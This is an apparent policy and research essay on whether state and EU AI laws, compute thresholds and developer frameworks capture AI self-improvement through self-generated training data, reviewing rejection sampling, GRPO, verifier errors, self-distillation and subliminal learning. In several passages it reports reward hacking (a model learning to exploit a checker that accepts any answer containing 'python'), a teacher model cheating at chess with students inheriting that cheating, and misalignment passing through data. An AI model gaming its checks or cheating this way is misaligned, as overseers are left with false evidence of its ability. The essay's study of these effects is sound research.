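New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definition as California's law, including the wording on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it leaves the same uncertainty about generated data. The governor signed the act in March 2026, after lawmakers rewrote it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two states differ on other matters, such as the deadline for developers to report a serious safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

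The original version of RAISE, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did cover distillation. It counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from another frontier model and spent more than $5 million on computing power for its final training run. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article, including this clause, and put the California definition in its place.

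Even the original clause would rarely have covered a model distilled from its own earlier version. It defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". B is the same size as A, so it would have fallen outside the definition. B is also supposed to be better than A, which doesn't fit "similar or equivalent" well. The clause also covered only supervised learning (roughly, imitating given examples), not reinforcement learning. It would have applied to a company that shrank its old flagship into a cheaper model, provided the old one was a frontier model. Lawmakers seem to have been worried about inexpensive copies of powerful systems, which is reasonable but has little to do with self-improvement.

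The new version also has no equivalent to a more relevant provision of the original law, which required a developer's testing procedure to consider whether its model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that would increase the risk of critical harm. A developer would have had to consider this risk before releasing A, even if A's only contribution to B was to write its training data.

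Under the current definitions, a student model trained from scratch counts as a frontier model only if its own training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, however powerful its teacher was. A model fine-tuned from one already above that threshold is also above it, whatever data the developer uses.

Neither state lists self-improvement as a danger. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A sharp acceleration in AI progress is not such an incident, though it could lead to one.

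The law can still cover self-improvement through a developer's own rules. Both states require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. If a developer put a self-improvement threshold in that framework, breaking its own rule could violate the law. OpenAI's designated document in California is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, while its High and Critical levels for AI Self-improvement are in the separate *Preparedness Framework*. One advantage of this separation is that OpenAI can apply the *Preparedness Framework* to models below the legal compute thresholds, since it doesn't tie that framework to them.

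### What a compute count catches and misses

A compute count captures self-generated data when there is a lot of it. The EU's version does this best because it includes discarded attempts, which can account for most of the compute. A developer can also estimate the total before training ends, when the finished model's capabilities are still unknown.

California requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and New York will require the same. These laws therefore cover a frontier model that only writes training data for its successor, whereas OpenAI's and Google's testing rules deal mainly with models intended for release.

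The count can be a misleading sign of self-improvement, though, because it can fall when a model gets better at producing its own training data. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model in the table improves enough that the developer can keep one token in two instead of one in ten. Generating the same trillion useful tokens now takes 0.8 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 4 × 10²⁴, and the total drops to 9.2 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold.

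Better training methods have a similar effect. With the threefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, after two years a model trained just under a fixed compute threshold could be as capable as one that would once have needed nine times as many operations. If self-generated data made methods improve faster, the threshold would become outdated sooner. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

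The count also doesn't measure speed. If the developer keeps training the same weights in the fast series from B to C, D and beyond, each model's count includes the operations used for the one before. The series would eventually cross the line, but so would a slow series that used the same number of operations. After that, the law has no higher compute line that would mark an acceleration. The leading companies passed the EU's line some time ago, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The drafters of the Code had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk rules, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

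Under the EU guidelines, developers needn't count computing power that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into more efficient training. This exclusion could become important as AI takes over more research. If an AI agent ran the experiments, drew the lessons and changed the training procedure itself, the exclusion as worded would not apply, and the experiments would count under the general rule. The Commission probably didn't have automated researchers in mind, but this wording would still make the EU's total rise when AI replaces people in research. The increase would reflect only the computing power the agent used, not the value of its discoveries.

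California may revise its definition soon. The California Department of Technology must review it every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists what the review must consider. The criteria favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Counting generated data does poorly on all three. A developer may not know in advance how many attempts it will discard, and an outsider who inspects the finished training set will see only the attempts the developer kept.

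## Training on the model's own checked answers

The run from A to B is one pass through a five-step loop that developers now use on most reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer.

1. The developer gives the model a problem and samples several answers. The answers differ because the model picks each word partly at random.
2. A verifier scores each answer, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
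3. The developer either throws away the answers that scored 0 or keeps them all and weights each one by its score.
4. A training step makes the high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The updated model attempts more problems, and the loop starts again.

In rejection sampling, as in the run from A to B, the developer filters one large batch of answers before training. Expert iteration repeats the filtering and training for several rounds. Its name comes from a 2017 method that combined a model with a slow search procedure to form an "expert", then trained the model to reproduce the expert's choices without the search. For model A, the checking program takes the place of the search. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards runs the same loop in much smaller steps, often updating the model after a few hundred answers and drawing the next answers from the updated version.

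### Why filtering is a form of reinforcement learning

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes answer y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be that answer's score. Training aims for the highest average score over the problems and the model's own answers:

J = E[r(x, y)]

With scores of 0 and 1, J is simply the share of attempts that are right. Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, raise J by moving the model's weights in this direction:

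∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x)]

The term ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes answer y more likely, and imitation training moves the weights in this same direction when y is an example to copy. Multiplying this term by 0 removes a wrong answer from the average, and multiplying it by 1 leaves a right answer unchanged. Following the policy gradient therefore means imitating only the right answers. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed this out about the filter they used in *STaR*.

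The match is exact only for the first update, because the formula requires answers from the current model, while rejection sampling keeps training on answers from the old one. Reusing old answers makes rejection sampling simpler to run on a very large model, but it wastes more samples because, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) notes, an updated model's answers pass the verifier more often.

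The most common algorithm for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), also trains the model on its wrong answers. It samples a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the wrong answers less likely. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

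The methods also differ in how much weight they give hard problems. Let p be the model's chance of solving a problem. The plain policy gradient raises the average of p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that rejection sampling raises the average logarithm of p, provided the developer keeps the same number of right answers for every problem, while GRPO raises the average arcsine of the square root of p. If the model solves one problem 5 percent of the time and another half the time, a small gain on the harder one counts ten times as much as an equal gain on the easier one under rejection sampling, about 2.3 times as much under GRPO, and the same under the plain policy gradient.

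Self-training and reinforcement learning differ only in timing and weighting. A developer could switch from one to the other by changing how often it draws new samples, so a definition of self-improvement that covered self-training but not reinforcement learning would be hard to defend.

A definition that covered both would include almost every reasoning model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards underpins most open reasoning models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the method as central to OpenAI's o1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5. The method has also spread well beyond mathematics. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA used it to train a model on tasks including software engineering, web search and office work, with 16 attempts at each task.

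### A worked case with good and bad checkers

Suppose a developer has 1,000 problems and a model that gets each one right 30 percent of the time, and the model attempts each problem eight times. All eight attempts fail with probability 0.7⁸, or about 5.8 percent. With a perfect checker, about 942 problems therefore yield at least one training example, and about 2,400 of the 8,000 answers pass.

Real problem sets are less even than this. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), a mathematics model almost always solved about 40 percent of the problems in one large collection and almost never solved about 18 percent. As an extreme case, suppose the model always solves 300 of the 1,000 problems and never solves the other 700. Its average is still 30 percent and 2,400 answers still pass, but only 300 problems yield an example, and the model could already solve all of them. GRPO would teach the model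 nothing, because the loop needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Checkers also make mistakes, either rejecting right answers (false negatives) or accepting wrong ones (false positives). Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2 percent of right answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. The table uses those rates for the even case, in which the model solves each problem 30 percent of the time, with the checker's errors assumed to fall at random.

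| Checker | Problems with an accepted answer | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 942 | 2,400 | 0 | 0% |
| Rule-based | 918 | 2,150 | 0 | 0% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers, otherwise perfect | 975 | 2,400 | 560 | 19% |
| Language model | 995 | 2,011 | 1,882 | 48% |

The worst checker yields training examples for the most problems, so a developer who looked only at the size of the data set would think it was the best. False positives also add more errors to the data on hard problems, because the model gives more wrong answers that the checker could accept. If the model were right only 5 percent of the time and the checker accepted 10 percent of wrong answers, about two-thirds of the resulting data would be wrong.

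Even so, reinforcement learning can tolerate a lot of random error. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a checker's quality as one minus its false-positive rate minus its false-negative rate. The model still learns if this figure is above zero, though more slowly, and gets worse if it is below zero. The language-model checker in the table scores 0.50. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the scores on 40 percent of the questions, and a model still improved from 5 to 72 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 percent when the scores were right.

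Checker errors that the model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. Another study in the survey used a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy on its arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent with a sound checker, because training had rewarded using that word instead of doing the arithmetic correctly. In such a run, the measured reward rises while the model's ability falls, so a developer can't treat a rising reward as evidence of self-improvement.

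### From STaR to ReST-EM

Zelikman and colleagues started STaR with a 6-billion-parameter model, 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the correct answers and ten worked examples of reasoning. They trained the model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to the right answer. When the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead there, which gave them training examples for problems it couldn't yet solve. STaR reached 72.5 percent accuracy, 12.5 points more than the same model trained on the questions and answers without reasoning.

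STaR checked the model's answers against reference answers. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used no reference answers. The model answered each question 32 times, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to the most common answer for training. This works when the most common answer is usually right, and they found that it was right more often when more of the 32 answers agreed. Accuracy on grade-school word problems rose from 74.4 to 82.1 percent. People still supplied the questions and a few worked examples, but agreement among the model's own answers served as the verifier, so this is self-improvement in a stronger sense than the run from A to B.

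*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a version of the method, called ReST-EM, to larger models and harder problems. It used 7,500 competition mathematics problems with reference answers and 2,342 programming problems with test suites, all from public collections. The model generated 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the researchers kept at most ten correct ones so that easy problems wouldn't dominate the data. After three rounds, Google's PaLM 2-L model solved 41.9 percent of the mathematics test. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3 percent, so some of the benefit came from sampling again from the improved model. On programming, a second round lowered the test score, probably because the model had begun to overfit to the small set of problems.

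Singh and colleagues also compared ReST-EM with training on human-written data. They took about 5,000 mathematics problems and trained one copy of the model on one human solution to each, and another copy on one of the model's own solutions to each. The copy trained on the model's own solutions did better. They suggest that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write anyway. The smaller PaLM 2-S learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from its own, probably because the larger model could solve more of the problems.

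### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known result of this kind is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The Chinese company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained. It then trained the model using reinforcement learning with GRPO, skipping the usual stage of imitating good solutions.

Correctness and format counted equally toward the reward. A program judged correctness by comparing the final answer with a reference or by running code against tests. The model met the format requirement by putting its reasoning and answer inside the right markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training.

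At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, it wrote about 5.3 million answers, roughly five times as many as A did. The run used 512 specialised chips for about 198 hours and would have cost about $202,000 at rental prices, excluding the base model's pretraining.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's written reasoning grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" appeared five to seven times as often. DeepSeek calls this "self-evolution", and the reward did not specify those habits.

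People shaped the run in less visible ways, though. Both accuracy and answer length jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum length of an answer. The developers also supplied the problems. For its reasoning work, DeepSeek lists 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, and it left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically. DeepSeek credits the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text for the base model's ability to produce plausible attempts. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so a little of what looks like self-taught reasoning may have come from those models.

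The quality of the base model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, which made no meaningful progress on the AIME. It later trained a 32-billion-parameter model on its own attempts for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 47.0 percent. Training the same base model to imitate examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, raised the score to 72.6 percent with far less computation. The small model therefore gained much more from a strong teacher than from its own practice. But R1 had no comparable teacher for its own reasoning, and a company at the frontier is in the same position.

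R1's training was very close to the run from A to B. DeepSeek took an intermediate model that had been through reinforcement learning, sampled several answers to each problem and kept about 600,000 correct ones. It then trained DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on those and about 200,000 examples of other kinds, followed by another round of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes the same approach for a model that acts in the physical world. Its developers kept about a million examples of reasoning from one round of reinforcement learning and used them to retrain the original pretrained model before a second round.

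### What the 2026 experiments add

Developers of large models seldom publish experiments that isolate the causes of improvement, so the most careful comparisons use small models. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared rejection sampling with GRPO, using the same 73 problems and the same checker for both. Each artificial problem required the model to filter and transform a range of integers, then report a count, sum or median. A human-written program generated the problems and computed the answers. The 4-billion-parameter base model solved 67.3 percent of 300 new problems. After one round of rejection sampling, it solved 66.9 percent. Trained with GRPO instead, it solved 77.8 percent, mostly because it reliably solved problems it had previously solved only occasionally. Three rounds of rejection sampling reached 70.1 percent, closing about 30 percent of the gap between one round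 and GRPO.

Part of the difference may come from how the two methods treat hard problems. Chaudhry's rejection sampling kept every distinct right answer, so easy problems dominated the training data: in the version with 100 problems of mixed difficulty, the hardest third supplied only 595 of the 7,961 examples. GRPO gained most on those hard problems. The study covers only one kind of task and one base model, but it gives a reason not to treat the run from A to B as typical. A single round of training on filtered answers may not improve accuracy, even when reinforcement learning on the same problems improves it considerably.

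Chaudhry also tested whether the model's own text was enough to produce the gain. With the correctness score, GRPO on the mixed problems brought the model to 78.7 percent. When the score rewarded any clearly stated answer, right or wrong, the model ended at 63.7 percent, and when a virtual coin toss decided the score, it fell to 47.7 percent. These were single runs, but the differences are large. The model trained on its own answers in all three runs, but it improved only when a program written by people scored those answers for correctness.

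A formal program verifier is a stricter source of such information. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write code in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier can prove that a program meets its specification. The average score on problems held back from training rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The score on the training problems kept improving after that peak, which is a sign of the same overfitting that Singh and colleagues saw. Dafny's designers supplied the verifier, and the model succeeded so rarely at first that nearly all the measured ability appeared during training.

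A model can also get better at solving problems by learning to judge its own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had models attempt problems from a set of 17,000 with reference answers, then rewarded them only for judging correctly whether each attempt was right. Their smallest model averaged 21.7 percent on six mathematics tests, compared with 20.2 percent after ordinary training to solve the problems. The largest scored 38.4 percent, compared with 38.9 after ordinary training, but used about a quarter as many words. Ordinary training did little to improve the models' ability to judge answers. A definition of self-improvement limited to models that imitate their own good answers would exclude this method, which depends just as heavily on self-generated data.

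The comparison with human-written solutions is less settled than the earlier work suggests. In *Third Eye*, Dutta, Padala and colleagues (2026) trained small models on their own corrected solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and copies of those models on the reference solutions to the same problems. The copies did 11.56 points worse, averaged over the trained task, related tasks and general knowledge. But the reference solutions were only about half as long, and the copies learned to write short answers and made more syntax errors in their code. Dutta and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that correct human solutions are worse teaching material.

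Learning from their own solutions also did not make these models better overall. For the two models in the main comparison, one update had an average effect close to zero, and a second update, on solutions that the updated models wrote, lowered the average by 1.8 points. Each update used only two problems, repeated many times, so the experiment is a poor guide to what happens with 600,000. It does show that training on a model's own solutions can work better than training on human-written ones without improving on the original model.

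### Who writes the problems and the checkers

Except for the majority vote of Huang and colleagues, all these gains depended on a way of judging correctness that came from outside the model being trained, so the method works only on tasks where one exists. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers ran reinforcement learning only on problems with an unambiguous automatic check, because errors in a learned judge could have drowned out the training signal. Extending the method to a new field therefore requires skilled engineers to collect problems and build reliable checks.

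AI has started to do some of this work. For several thousand programming-contest problems without public test cases, DeepSeek had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generate tests. DeepSeek then used known correct and incorrect solutions to pick out the tests that worked. A result in Gupta and Joshi's survey suggests this filtering was necessary. Tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective 61.9 percent of the time and rejected the known correct fix.

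This kind of engineering work could bring self-generated data within Anthropic's attribution condition, even if the training loop were still the one Zelikman and colleagues used in 2022.

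## Distilling a model's outputs into itself or its successor

The training loops described so far need a verifier to score each answer. Distillation does not need one, because the student learns by copying the teacher's output, whether or not it is correct.

### What the student copies

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every token that could come next and then picks one. A developer can have the student copy either the tokens the teacher picked or the probabilities behind them. Copying the tokens is ordinary imitation. For a prompt x and a teacher's text y, training lowers

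L = −Σₙ log p_S(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

where yₙ is the nth token of the text and p_S is the probability the student gives it. Copying the probabilities means lowering the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student at each position:

KL = Σᵥ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. If the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the student gives them 40, 40 and 20, the divergence is about 0.18. A single token from the teacher would carry much less information than these probabilities, because it doesn't show how the teacher ranks the alternatives.

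In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text itself, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position. According to *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), this reduces a mismatch in the older approach, in which the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue from its own.

### How a model can learn from an equal

The most familiar use of distillation is to train a small model on a large model's outputs, as when DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's reasoning. That did not improve DeepSeek's best model. A developer who trains a model on its own outputs, or on its predecessor's, usually wants the trained model to be better than the one that produced the data.

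For a student model to improve on its teacher, the teacher needs an advantage when it produces the training data, such as extra attempts, more thinking time or additional information. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's most common answer across multiple attempts was right more often than its answer from a single attempt, so a student trained on such majority answers might achieve some of that gain in one attempt.

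Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, tested this with no outside judge of the training data. They took 53,125 mathematics, 26,041 science and 9,168 programming questions from a public collection and discarded the supplied answers. A model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family wrote eight solutions to each question and checked them in three stages. It first inferred the question from the solution and compared the result with the original. It then looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and finally judged whether the solution was complete and correct. Each stage ran five times, and a solution had to pass every run. Lee and Liang then trained the model on the first accepted solution to each question.

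The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy, in percent. The middle column is for a copy trained on its own solutions without the checks.

| Test | Original model | Trained on unfiltered solutions | Trained on accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
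| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

The average gain from accepted solutions was 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The abstract gives figures twice as large because it adds the gains on the two tests in each field. Lee and Liang stress that training on unfiltered outputs can hurt a model, but in their results it did so only in programming. Even there the evidence is mixed, since they cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model got better at writing code by training on its own unfiltered outputs.

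When Lee and Liang replaced the three checking stages with a single question about whether the solution was correct, the average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 to 4.9 points. It also fell to 4.9 when they trained on every accepted solution instead of one per question.

Some of these differences are probably luck. With eight solutions per question, repeating each check three times gave a gain of 1.7 points on AIME, while repeating it five times gave 10.0. The direction of the result is more convincing than its size, because the average improved in all three fields for models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The experiment also relied partly on human answers, because Lee and Liang used other tests with known answers to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep.

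Still, the model verified its own solutions here, as in the majority-vote experiment by Huang and colleagues. The result also shows a positive generation-verification gap, since the solutions the model accepted were better training data than its unchecked ones.

### Cheaper ability and new ability

Lee and Liang also tried applying the same checks whenever the original, unchanged model answered a test question. This took up to 168 calls to the model per question, 8 to write solutions and 160 to check them. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 68.0 percent on AIME and 45.3 on HMMT, slightly below the trained model's scores with one call. The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher with the checks on AIME and higher with training on HMMT.

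So training mostly let the model use an existing ability with fewer calls. A safety tester who allowed the original model 168 calls per question would have seen nearly all of the improvement in mathematics before training. The developer does the checking in advance, using up to 8.9 million calls for the mathematics questions. Not counting the training itself, the new model saves that many calls after answering about 53,000 questions.

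Lower cost can bring a model to a threshold even if the model can do nothing new. Anthropic's substitution route limits the cost of replacing its researchers, so a model that could do their work only with 168 calls at every step might be too expensive to qualify. If self-distillation reduced that to one call, the company could reach the threshold even if its model could do no more than before with unlimited computing power.

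### A teacher that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation gives the teacher extra information instead of extra attempts. The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The same model, with a worked solution added to its prompt, acts as the teacher and supplies probabilities at each position of that attempt. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses this loss at each position:

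ℓ = Σₐ min( q(a | s, z) log [q(a | s, z) / p(a | s)], 0.05 )

Here s is the problem and the attempt so far, a is a possible next token, and z is the information that only the teacher has. The teacher's probabilities are q and the student's are p. This is the KL divergence again, with each term capped at 0.05 so that no single token can dominate the training.

This method gives the student feedback at every token, even when all its attempts fail, whereas GRPO scores each answer as a whole. The extra information is usually a verified solution, but *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists demonstrations and feedback on the attempt, such as a failed software test. Some versions use an answer that the model's own attempts agree on, so nobody has to supply a solution.

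The solution does not have to be correct. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher worked solutions from a larger expert model, some ending in the right answer and some in a wrong one. Students learned about equally well from both. When the researchers instead fine-tuned students directly on the expert's solutions, as a baseline, the wrong ones produced significantly weaker students. Right and wrong solutions changed the teacher's probabilities in nearly the same way at almost every token, differing mainly at the final answer, which is only a small part of the loss. The students apparently learned from how the expert reasons, much more than from its answers.

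This experiment also shows that the label "self-distillation" can mislead. The student and teacher had the same weights, but the useful information came from a larger, more capable model. A definition of self-improvement based only on whether the teacher and student were the same model would still include this case. The source of the teacher's advantage is a better criterion. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, the advantage came from the model's own extra computation.

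### What developers disclose

Frontier developers train new models on text from earlier ones. The clearest evidence is in the training summaries they publish for the EU, which follow a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also used specialised internal models and models from other companies, in areas where suitable training data is scarce.

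Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers the whole Gemini 3 Pro family and states that Google used Gemini 3 models to generate synthetic data. The family was therefore trained partly on outputs from its own members, but the summary doesn't show which model's outputs were used to train which model. AIAL, a Dublin research group that grades these summaries, criticises Google in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* for covering significantly different models in a single document.

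Anthropic discloses less about its teacher models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that some synthetic data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market, but doesn't name them. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic mentions only "synthetic data generated by other models". AIAL's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gave the Opus summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and noted that the summary does not list the models that generated the data. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic's researchers were using an unreleased model, called Model 2 in the company's risk report, to write software and generate AI training data.

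None of the three summaries gives the amount of synthetic text. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's training text totals more than 10 trillion tokens, but earlier models could have written 1 percent of it or 50 percent. The summaries also omit how the developer filtered the data and how much the synthetic text improved the new model. An outsider would especially need that last figure to apply Anthropic's attribution condition.

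### Traits that pass through the data

A student can pick up more from its teacher than the developer intended. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. After the company launched GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 percent more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or similar creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin".

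The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many examples of it in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model used words like "goblin" more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had the personality. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the developer rewards a habit, the model's outputs contain more of it, and training on those outputs strengthens it further. This trait was at least easy to find, because a word search detects it.

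In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, trained a student model on them without the instruction about owls, and asked the student for its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), with GPT-4.1 the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent when the teacher had no favourite. The preference also passed through computer code. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

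The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. Cloud and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for this, which a simplified version makes easier to follow. Suppose the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that made it love owls. Let J be a matrix that records how much the model's outputs on some text change with each weight. The teacher's outputs on that text then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

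δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever the text is about. The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights, as they do when a model is trained on its own outputs. If they start from different weights, δ no longer describes the difference between the two models.

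### How far the effect extends

Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that a favourite animal is a very simple trait, so Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complex ones in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, had it answer unrelated questions, and removed anything to do with counting or spelling. Training a student on the answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3 to 44.1 percent, while a student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6 percent. Changing which parts of the models they trained raised the first student's score to 59.8 percent. The teacher scored over 95 percent in both versions.

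They also trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, trained only on number sequences, replied in French to 23.5 percent of such prompts and never to prompts with a man's name or no name. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game that it could not win honestly. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model.

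These results show that such transfer is possible, but Dubiński and colleagues don't claim it is common in commercial training. The students never matched their teachers. In the chess experiment and the main French one, they learned from the teacher's probabilities, which carry more information than the numbers alone. When the students in the French experiment had only the numbers, the researchers needed 50 times as much data to get a weaker effect.

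In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. They found that the effect depended on the size of the add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf as its favourite animal 50.4 percent of the time when the test used the same standard opening instructions as its training, but 12.9 percent without them, not far above the original model's 8.9 percent.

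*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find transfer when all the weights were trained, though in a much smaller model. A shared starting point was not strictly necessary, but it made a very large difference. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had the same design but different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19 percent and 0.8 points.

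Filtering the text may not help much. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often each number appeared, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another. They also found transfer in on-policy distillation, where the student writes all the text and there is no teacher text to filter.

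Because the starting point matters, the risk is probably greater within a family of models than between generations. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-6 Astra is not a modification of an earlier model, so the kind of transfer seen in the numbers-and-owls example should be weak from GPT-5.6. Google's later Gemini 3 models, by contrast, are based on Gemini 3 Pro, and Gemini 3 models generated some of the family's training data.

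### Which clause should cover inherited traits

Subliminal learning is a poor reason to count training on a model's own outputs as self-improvement. A student can inherit a harmful trait without becoming more capable, and could even become less capable. The letter-counting student did gain an ability, but its teacher had already learned it from 39,600 examples with correct answers. If a self-improvement threshold covered inherited traits, it would apply to weak models that couldn't speed up AI research. It would also trigger the wrong safeguards, since tighter security on a model's weights doesn't remove a harmful trait from the model.

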